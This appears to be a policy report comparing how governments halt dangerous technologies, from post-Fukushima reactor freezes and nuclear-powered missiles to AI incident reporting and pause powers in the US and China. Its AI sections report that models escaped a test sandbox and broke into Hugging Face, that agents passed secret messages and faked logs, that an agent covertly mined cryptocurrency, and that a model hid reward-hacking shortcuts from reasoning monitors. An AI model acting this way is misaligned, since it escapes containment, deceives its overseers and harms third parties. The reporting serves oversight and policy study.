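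On 16 March 2011, five days after the tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan, China's State Council stopped approving new reactors and ordered inspections of those operating or under construction. China was then building more reactors than any other country. The freeze lasted until October 2012, when the government allowed new coastal plants but no inland ones for the rest of its five-year plan. State companies could not use shareholder lawsuits or court orders to resist the freeze.

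The freeze did not close any working reactor, and the government still wanted nuclear power. The United States did not pause licensing. In February 2012 its independent regulator approved two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia by four votes to one. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against because the licence did not require the owners to make the safety changes prompted by Fukushima. An independent regulator can therefore be less willing to stop than a government that commands the industry, though in this case the public could read the chairman's objection.

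Germany went further than either country. Chancellor Angela Merkel had extended the lives of the country's reactors in 2010. Days after the Fukushima disaster, and shortly before an important state election, she shut the oldest ones, and parliament later voted to close the rest by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023. Private companies owned most of the reactors, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. Private ownership made the halt more expensive but did not prevent it, because voters wanted the reactors closed.

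### Giving up a nuclear-powered missile

In 1964 the United States cancelled Project Pluto, its effort to build a nuclear-powered cruise missile, although a rival could still build one. The same was true of biological weapons when President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. Work on Pluto had begun at government laboratories in the 1950s. A reactor would have heated the air passing through the engine, so the missile could have flown thousands of miles at three times the speed of sound without running out of fuel. The reactor had little shielding and would have spread radiation along the missile's route.

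In May 1964 engineers in Nevada successfully ran a full-size engine for Pluto, a nuclear-powered missile, on the ground for about five minutes. The Pentagon cancelled the programme that July, after seven and a half years and about $260 million. Nobody had found a safe place to fly the missile, which might have gone out of control and carried a running reactor over a city. Some officials also thought it would provoke the Soviet Union into building a similar missile.

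Restraint only partly explains the cancellation of Pluto. The United States already had ballistic missiles that reached their targets much faster, cost less and were harder to shoot down, so it lost little by giving Pluto up. If ballistic missiles had failed, Pluto's dangers might not have been enough to end the programme.

Russia took up the idea half a century later. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin unveiled the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and presented his new weapons as a reply to America's 2002 withdrawal from a treaty limiting missile defences. This resembles the pattern Evangelista found in the Soviet Union, where leaders ordered weapons in response to foreign moves.

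On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range on the White Sea killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. The defence ministry said radiation levels were normal, while the nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise and then deleted its notice. Rosatom said its staff had been working on a rocket engine with a radioactive power source. Russia has not confirmed the account of American officials, who said a nuclear reaction had started while a crew was recovering a Burevestnik missile from the seabed after an earlier failed test.

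The programme continued after the accident. Putin gave awards to the dead men's widows that November and told them that Russia would perfect the weapon regardless. In October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, the head of the armed forces, told him that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Norwegian intelligence confirmed a launch, but the distance figure comes from Russia.

Both countries had ballistic missiles that could reach the target, so that alternative does not explain why they chose differently. Russia was worried about American missile defences, whereas the United States faced no comparable Soviet system in 1964. Pluto's engineers also had to persuade Pentagon officials who could buy cheaper missiles and had made no public promises about this one. Putin had publicly announced the Burevestnik himself, and no one else in Russia could cancel it. An American president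 who had done the same might have been just as reluctant to back down, but Congress could have refused to fund the missile, as it did with Boeing's airliner.

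## What statistical studies say about ownership and safety

Pluto and the Burevestnik are only two programmes, and a writer with a different view could have picked another pair. Researchers who count every violation or death across hundreds of workplaces have less room to pick cases that suit their view. Weapons programmes are too few and too secret to study this way, so the best studies cover power plants, water utilities and mines.

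### Public and private plants under the same laws

The US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act apply to government-owned and private plants alike, so researchers can check which kind of owner obeys them better. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared 4,111 power plants and hospitals from 2000 to 2011, about one in eight of them public, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, most of them public. They allowed for size, state, year, past violations and the wealth of the surrounding county. Public owners did worse on all four measures:

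| Measure, per year | Average | Difference for public owners |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking clean-air rules | 11% | 9% higher |
| Power plants and hospitals with serious or persistent breaches | 5% | 20% higher |
| Health violations per water utility | 0.15 | 14% higher |
| Monitoring violations per water utility | 0.69 | 29% higher |

A health violation means that the water contained too much of a contaminant or that the utility skipped a required treatment. A monitoring violation means that staff failed to take samples or report results. Konisky and Teodoro think monitoring violations reveal more about management, because a utility may draw from a dirty river through no fault of its own.

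Regulators were also about 20 percent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that had broken the clean-air rules. Public owners seemed to get slightly fewer sanctions of other kinds, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

Money and politics could explain both patterns. A private utility can usually recover the cost of new equipment through its prices, while the manager of a city waterworks must persuade politicians to raise the rates. If the waterworks is fined, the residents whom the regulator is trying to protect end up paying, and the environmental regulator cannot realistically shut down the US Navy. Public bodies also have allies in government. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of court decisions over a dam that broke environmental law, but Congress then exempted the dam. In 1977, the political scientists James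 Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal warned that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

The differences are modest, and ownership may not have caused all of them. Governments often run the services that no company wants, so public plants may have harder jobs in ways the studies did not control for. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other large source of air pollution to the sample, public owners still broke the rules more often, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. Many of the violations were also procedural, such as missing a water sample, and did not necessarily harm anyone.

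### Reactors that changed owners

A stronger design compares safety at the same plant before and after a change of owner. Around 2000, price-regulated American utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity on competitive markets. Most of the sellers were already private companies, so the sales tested the effect of competition, not of private ownership. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at the others over the same years, to cancel out any nationwide trend.

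Safety improved at the sold reactors. They had fewer unplanned emergency shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Their output also rose, by about 10 percentage points according to separate research that Hausman cites, so the safety gains did not come from running the plants less.

Her explanation is that a competitive owner loses a lot of money when a reactor stops. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour and spends $20 to produce it. It produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and earns $30 on each, or $720,000, so a 30-day shutdown costs $21.6 million before any repairs. Under the old rules, a utility could charge its customers for most of its costs, so it had less reason to prevent shutdowns.

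The improvement may be smaller than Hausman thought. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) reanalyzed emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which was statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. The two sides disagree about whether the sales improved safety, but neither found that the sales had made it worse.

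The evidence from other industries is similar. Bier, Joosten and colleagues studied the deregulation of American airlines and railways and of British nuclear power for the US nuclear regulator. According to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, they found no widespread safety lapses, and the long-term records of the airlines and railways improved. But they warned that rapid change, staff cuts and financial pressure could cause trouble during the transition.

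Fires and shutdowns happen often enough to compare statistically, but catastrophes do not. If a reactor's annual risk of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 and new owners doubled it, the chance that all 48 reactors would get through a decade without one would fall from about 95 percent to 91 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the risk had not doubled. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small incidents also have a lower risk of disaster, but engineers who study accidents do not always agree.

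She adds that her result depends on a strict regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, because limited liability gives a company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. The result may also not hold for plants about to close, whose owners have little future profit to protect.

Event counts also depend on what operators report. Bizet (2017) studied safety incidents at French nuclear stations, which a single state-controlled company runs. Stations under closer local monitoring followed the reporting rules better but took no more care over safety. Emergency shutdowns and fires, which Hausman used, are harder to leave unreported than minor lapses.

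### Who supervised China's coal mines

In China, the government twice changed who supervised safety at its largest coal mines, without selling them. Until March 1998, the Ministry of Coal Industry in Beijing managed these "key state mines", which produced nearly half of China's coal. Most were losing money, so the central government handed their management and safety supervision to the provinces. In February 2001 it took back safety supervision but left management with the provinces.

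In *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (2011), Jia and Nie used these changes to study coal mine deaths in 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. They suspected that local officials let mines cut corners in return for money. After 81 miners died in a flooded mine in Nandan county in 2001, local officials helped the owner hide the accident, and the head of the county was later found to have taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes.

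In their model, a mining firm can dig safely at high cost or dangerously at low cost, but it needs a local official's permission for the dangerous method. The official asks for a share of the firm's income as a bribe, and he also gains from the local government's coal tax. The larger the local share of that tax, the more he wants the mine to produce, so he asks for a smaller bribe to avoid discouraging production.

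For example, suppose the tax rate is 20 percent, any given output costs four times as much to mine safely, and arranging the bribe wastes a tenth of the firm's income. If safe mining earns the firm 100, and the expected fine for an accident is 10, their formulas give these results:

| Share of coal tax the local government keeps | Bribe, as a share of the firm's after-tax income | Firm's profit from dangerous mining |
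|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 71 |
| Half | 44% | 93 |
| All | 38% | 117 |

The firm mines unsafely only in the last row. If more newspapers tripled the chance of discovery, the expected fine would rise to 30 and the profit would fall to 97, so the firm would mine safely. In practice, an official might accept a smaller bribe to save the deal in the middle row, so the exact turning point is not very informative. The official would also take a bribe only if he expected to gain more than he risked by losing his career.

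The death rate in key state mines averaged 2.45 per million tonnes of coal over the whole period. Jia and Nie estimate that it was 1.0 to 1.3 higher while the provinces were in charge. Because every province switched at the same time, they had no unaffected group for comparison, and other problems in Chinese mining between 1998 and 2000 could have contributed to the increase. The estimate is only marginally significant once they allow for lasting differences between provinces.

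Jia and Nie's better evidence concerns the provincial vice-governors responsible for safety. About 43 percent were natives of the province they served, and Jia and Nie reasoned that a native would have the personal ties that illegal deals require. Between 1998 and 2000, provinces with a native in the post had roughly four more deaths per million tonnes of coal than the others. Having a native in the post made no clear difference before 1998, and little after 2001. A slump in the coal industry would not explain why deaths rose mainly in provinces with a native in the post. The result held when they dropped an extreme figure from Zhejiang province, but it rests on only three years and 22 provinces.

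Provinces with more newspapers per head had fewer deaths, as the model predicts. This link weakened when Jia and Nie allowed each province its own trend, and they call the finding preliminary. In the published version, Jia and Nie (2017) say more cautiously that decentralisation "is correlated with" more deaths.

### The fall in Chinese mining deaths

Chinese coal mining then became much safer. The official count of coal miners killed fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to 333 in 2018, although the country was mining far more coal by 2018. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, concludes that these figures almost certainly reflect a remarkable improvement.

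Official counts probably miss some deaths. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) showed that provincial counts cluster suspiciously just below official ceilings. But if the true toll in 2018 had still been 7,000, officials would have had to hide about 19 of every 20 deaths from families, workmates and Beijing, which is very hard to believe.

Wright gives part of the credit to economic growth, a changing labour market and a healthier coal industry, but he thinks government commitment was central to the speed and size of the fall. Shi and Xi, in *Race to Safety*, suggest how that commitment reached the mines. Using quarterly deaths in 163 coal-producing cities from 2001 to 2011, they found that deaths in a city tended to fall when deaths fell in other mining cities in the same province. They found no such link between neighbouring cities across a provincial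 border. Provincial leaders rank city officials against one another for promotion, so an official whose rivals improved had to improve as well.

The link grew stronger after 2005, when Beijing punished negligent officials more severely, and as national party congresses approached. It was weaker where the city's leader was a local, which fits Jia and Nie's findings. To test whether cities were merely copying each other's false figures, Shi and Xi looked at the last quarter of the year, when officials have the most reason to underreport, and at cities' distance from the provincial capital. They found that underreporting was unlikely to explain the pattern.

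This is a problem for the view that safety needs independent oversight, because the officials, the inspectors and the people who promoted them all belonged to the same party-state. The central government wanted fewer deaths and could count them every quarter. Rewards tied to death counts are much less useful for preventing a disaster that has not happened yet, because it has caused no deaths to count.

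### Former officials in the boardroom

Firms can also build ties to their regulators by hiring former officials who outranked those regulators. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, examined listed Chinese companies in mining, construction, chemicals and metals from 2008 to 2013. Their data cover 1,475 company-years and 1,332 deaths. They called a company connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held a post of at least that rank in provincial or central government.

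Companies connected to government through a former official had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, against 0.024 at other companies. After adjusting for size, industry and other differences, Fisman and Wang estimated that the death rate at connected companies was two to three times that of the rest. Individual companies also became more dangerous when a former official arrived and safer when one left. In an earlier draft with fewer years of data, Fisman and Wang (2013) estimated a ratio of five, so its exact size is uncertain.

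The connections seem to have kept inspectors away. In years without a fatal accident, the press reported no major safety violations at connected companies, but reported them just under 5 percent of the time at similar unconnected ones. This protection ended after a fatal accident. Over the next 30 trading days, shares in connected companies fell by as much as 9 percent relative to others, and the former officials often left within the year. Investors had apparently valued the companies' freedom to ignore safety rules, and the shares fell when they lost it.

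A company planning riskier work might hire a former vice-mayor for that reason, in which case the danger came before the political connection. Hidden deaths also complicate the comparison. The gap in reported deaths between connected and unconnected companies was smallest in coal mining, perhaps because remote mines with friends in local government can conceal accidents more easily.

Fisman and Wang found that the gap in death rates between politically connected companies and others narrowed after some provinces began refusing to promote safety regulators and other local officials who missed their safety targets. The death rate fell mainly at connected companies. Provinces chose when to adopt the rule, so this evidence is only suggestive.

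### Ownership, closeness and profit

Ownership had a fairly small effect in these studies. The American public plants broke only 9 to 29 percent more rules than private ones. Controlling for the state's shareholding did not change Fisman and Wang's results. The state owned the Chinese mines in Jia and Nie's study throughout, yet their death rates rose and fell.

International comparisons also suggest that differences in safety have causes other than ownership. According to Shi and Xi, China's coal mines had 15 times the death rate of India's around 2000, although India's coal industry was almost entirely state-owned. India dug most of its coal from open pits, which are safer than China's underground mines, so geology explains part of the gap.

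Closeness between the regulator and the regulated seems to matter more than ownership, at least in China, where native vice-governors and well-connected executives were each associated with at least twice as many deaths. The comparison with the American figures is loose, because those measure clean-air violations rather than deaths, and American regulators may have been strong enough to stop either kind of owner from doing much harm. Formal separation did not fully solve the problem in America either, since the environmental regulator fined city power plants less even though it did not own them.

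The profit motive encouraged safety at American reactors and discouraged it at Chinese mines. An American reactor made money only while it ran, and a strict regulator could shut it down, so its owner gained by avoiding safety problems. The operator of a Chinese mine could ignore a gas alarm and keep digging. Jia and Nie describe a 2010 explosion in Henan province that happened 22 hours after the gas had passed the safe limit and killed 32 miners.

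Soviet weapons plants met some of the conditions of the Chinese collusion model. The army's representatives wanted output almost as much as the factory directors did, and some signed false production reports with them. The model may explain why a military inspector tolerates a bad product, but researchers can't apply the death rates from the mines to nuclear weapons. They could count hundreds of mine deaths a year, while a nuclear arsenal may have only a handful of close calls in a decade, most of them secret.

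AI is a harder case in other ways. Mine inspectors know what a dangerous level of gas is, but experts still disagree about which test results should stop the release of a model. There are only a few frontier developers, and they change their products every few months, so a researcher could not repeat Hausman's comparison.

The incentives in these studies may apply to AI better than the numbers do. A government that took half the shares in an AI company, as Senator Sanders proposed, would gain from the company's growth much as a province gained from coal tax. Its regulators might also hesitate to punish a company whose losses fell on the public. But competition between private firms would not by itself reproduce the reactor result, because a reactor that malfunctions usually stops earning money, whereas a company can keep selling subscriptions to a model that helps a criminal write a virus.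 An AI developer would face the reactor owner's incentives only if a regulator could take a dangerous model off the market, and even then a company close to bankruptcy would have little future income to lose.

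## Reporting AI incidents in the United States and China

Regulators can take a dangerous AI model off the market only if they learn of the danger. Both the United States and China require some companies to report AI incidents, but most of these requirements apply only after serious harm has occurred. The American rules did not cover the largest AI incident of 2026.

### The American rules

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the most expensive models need. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

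- Somebody gets at a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
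- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to bring out such deception do not count.

Only the rule about deception covers near misses, because the others require that someone has already been harmed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to cases of actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

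A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must send the governor and the legislature an anonymized yearly summary of the combined incidents. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally.

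New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours to report an incident, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The law firm Davis Polk explains that reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services. Victims will not be able to sue under the act, so enforcement will depend on state officials.

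The federal government has tried but so far failed to override these laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. A bipartisan House draft would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them but would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's September report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Congress had passed neither by mid-November, when California's governor was still complaining that the federal government had created no meaningful oversight.

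If the federal government adopts an incident-reporting standard at least as strict as California's, the state's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow the federal standard instead. The White House task force that asked companies in October to report incidents promptly has not created such a standard, because its request has no legal force.

### The Chinese rules

China has no separate law on AI incidents. Its nearest equivalent is a set of cybersecurity reporting rules from the Cyberspace Administration. The rules have been in force since November 2025 and apply to anyone who runs a computer network. They sort incidents into four grades, and operators must report the top three. An incident reaches the lowest reportable grade if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan, about $700,000. California's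 threshold for property damage is more than a thousand times higher, though it covers only damage that an AI model helps to cause.

Chinese deadlines are also much shorter. An ordinary company must report to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration within four hours, and an operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, must report within one. A full account is due within 30 days of the end of the emergency. Under the rules, a company that hides an incident with serious consequences faces heavier punishment, while one that had taken reasonable precautions and reported promptly may receive lighter punishment or none.

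A separate regulation from 2023 covers generative AI services offered to the public. A provider that finds its model producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and inform the authorities. The regulation does not apply to models that a company uses only in its own research.

Chinese developers must also file public models with the regulator and test them before release. The technical standard that regulators have used since 2024 lists 31 risks, most of them about content, such as material that threatens state power, discriminates or infringes copyright. A model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable ones. These tests do not measure whether a model can break into a computer or deceive its developer, so a model capable of both could pass.

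| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | China, cybersecurity incidents | China, public generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception by a model | Critical safety incidents, with definitions close to California's | Damage to a network above set thresholds | Illegal content or illegal use |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | One to four hours for most operators | "Promptly" |
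| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Cyberspace Administration, police or the industry's regulator | The relevant regulators |
| What the public hears | A yearly anonymous summary | Not the individual reports | No duty to publish | No duty to publish |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the gravest cases | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |

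New York's penalties are as reported in eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* when the governor first signed the act. All the fines are small for companies that spend billions of dollars a year on computing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and placed them in a sandbox, an isolated environment connected to the outside only through an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as a possible source of the test answers and broke into its servers with stolen credentials. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped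 Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reconstructs these steps from OpenAI's account.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days later, and then made that public. It told Bloomberg it had also been in touch with law enforcement. In August a California emergency official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

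The law exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED explains that this leaves out the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text is a little less clear, because OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. A lawyer could argue that this was deception outside the exemption. The state would still have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the law does not define "materially".

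A Chinese laboratory in OpenAI's position might have had nothing to report either. The generative AI regulation would not apply to an internal test. Under the cybersecurity rules, whoever runs a damaged network must report the incident if the damage passes a threshold. The company that the agents broke into would have had four hours to report damage that large, and the laboratory would have had to report only if its own network was damaged that badly. The Chinese authorities would probably have heard about the attack sooner than California's did, but as a hacking case, and they might not have learned that an AI developer had lost control of its models.

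Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had got into other organisations' systems without permission. Reuters then linked OpenAI to a case in May, undisclosed by the company, in which agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 covered none of these incidents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

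In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, a group of experts advising the state recommended wider incident reporting and mandatory outside testing (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The legislature would have to pass most of these recommendations into law.

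### What companies tell by choice

Much of what outsiders know about faults in American models therefore comes from companies that had no duty to disclose them. Google published an example in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During a training run, Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts, which means getting a good score without properly doing the task. It accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 percent less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty had worked.

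Google's account of its training error gives the cause and the figures, so competitors can learn from it. Many developers read their models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and any of them could make the same mistake and see only reassuring results. Google cited the error as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Nobody was hurt, and SB 53 would not normally require a developer to report such an error.

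Companies choose what to publish, however, and they can also limit what outside investigators see. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI let them examine only the 18 days of activity from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged that it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. The inquiries into Windscale and Three Mile Island did examine such questions, and they could do so because governments had appointed them.

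### The dismissals at OpenAI

About a month after METR's report, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and did not say what information was involved.

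Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the researchers' letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three feared the company's messages about the case had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

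Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this on the public evidence. A company can have good reason to punish a leak, since details of how its agents broke out might help an attacker. But a secrecy rule can also stop a researcher from telling an investigator something that embarrasses the company, and the two cases look alike from outside.

SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager at their own company about a catastrophic danger. It does not protect warnings to a private evaluator such as METR. A researcher who wants legal protection for a warning outside the company must therefore go to a government office, which may know much less about the model than METR does.

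### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Government agencies can demand information that companies have not volunteered. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it did not need a new AI law.

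The inquiry is a poor substitute for routine reporting. The commission has to suspect a problem before it requests information, and it asks whether a company misled or harmed its customers. An agent that breaks out of a test without harming anyone may not raise that question. The documents the commission collects also do not automatically go to other developers who could learn from them.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used similar powers with mixed results. He sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition law. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. It also alleges that when he asked for details, the company sent little beyond blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.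 OpenAI says that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. An order to change its testing would matter more. The lawsuit may also discourage other companies from disclosing incidents, because OpenAI told a prosecutor how often it had lost control and the number became part of the case against it.

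### What Chinese developers disclose

Concordia found that only half of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluations with a recent release, which gives a rough idea of how much they tell the public. DeepSeek's disclosure has been partial. Its September 2025 paper in *Nature* on its R1 model included tests for harmful answers and for attempts to trick the model into giving them. The same month, the South China Morning Post, citing one unnamed person, reported that DeepSeek had also tested its models for "frontier risks", including the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks. The company did not publish those results, and it is not publicly known whether a Chinese regulator has seen them.

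Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has been more open. It published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia in July 2025. The framework sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. A model below the yellow line can be used normally, one between the lines needs extra safeguards, and one past the red line should not be used. The laboratory then tested a range of recent models and published the results. None crossed a red line, but most passed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the testers could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

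This comes closer to American practice than anything the government requires. But the framework is voluntary, and the laboratory mostly tested what finished models can do, which is different from reporting unexpected things they have done.

Chinese researchers have published at least one such report. In a technical paper at the end of 2025, an Alibaba team building an AI agent called ROME described how the agent, without being told to, had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The team found out when Alibaba's firewall raised an alarm. The account was a short passage in a long paper, and few people noticed it until the following March. The researchers evidently felt free to publish it, which is some evidence that Chinese firms do not conceal every failure.

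### How close either country comes to aviation

Pilots can report near misses to NASA without their employer's permission. NASA cannot punish them, and it publishes the reports. AI incident reporting in the United States has some of these features. Anyone may send California a report, and developers anywhere can read the accounts published by Google and METR. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack within weeks, whereas American nuclear weapons plants kept their reactor incidents quiet for up to 31 years.

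SB 53 leaves out most near misses, and its yearly summary will probably be too general to help engineers decide what to fix. The attorney general, who enforces the law, can also receive the reports, so a company that reports candidly may be giving evidence to the official who could sue it. The FAA's first reporting programme for pilots had the same weakness. The dismissals at OpenAI could also discourage reporting, since pilots report freely only if they expect to keep their jobs.

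China's rules, like aviation's and unlike California's, offer leniency to a company that reports promptly. They also require much faster reporting than California's. But the company reports to authorities that can punish it and that control what the press may print, and the rules do not require those authorities to warn other developers. The closest precedent is Chinese mining after 2007, when the government learned of disasters within hours and newspapers steered public attention elsewhere.

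How the Chinese system works in practice is unknown. The public record does not show whether any AI developer has reported a loss of control under the four-hour rule, whether the Cyberspace Administration would treat one as a cybersecurity incident, or whether the Administration has ever passed a lesson from one laboratory to another. It also does not show how often Chinese agents escape during testing. Several Western developers, including Google DeepMind and xAI, had disclosed no escapes by July, and KQED notes that this does not mean none happened. In the United States, though, a subpoena, a victim or a former employee may eventually reveal an undisclosed escape, as Hugging Face did when it announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

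## Slowing or stopping AI development in the United States and China

Once a company or a regulator learns that a model is dangerous, somebody has to be able to stop it, whether by ending a training run, keeping a finished model inside the company or withdrawing it from customers. Governments have so far used their powers mostly to restrict customers' access, but models can also cause harm during internal tests, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

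### What the companies promised

An AI company can stop its own training run at any time without asking anyone. Several companies promised to stop training if their safety work fell behind, but later loosened that promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 committed the company to pause training more powerful models whenever it could not meet the safety standards it had set for them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Time magazine's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the company would now delay development only if its leaders thought it was ahead of its competitors and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

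OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 ruled out further work on any model whose risks stayed "critical" after safeguards. A revision in April 2025 let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protection. This made OpenAI's caution depend on its rivals' behaviour, as the race model of Armstrong and colleagues would predict.

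At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Zhipu was the only mainland Chinese company among them. Other Chinese firms later joined a domestic pledge.

Companies have sometimes delayed releases. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, then released it the next month. But there is no public record of a leading developer ending a training run to keep one of these promises.

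A board may be unable to use its formal power to stop a company. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned five days later after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

### American regulators and courts

No American official has to approve an AI model before its release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). California can fine a developer under SB 53 but cannot use that law to block a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and would have let the attorney general seek a court order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

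The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn of 2026 would let the federal government block a model, but only after officials showed a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

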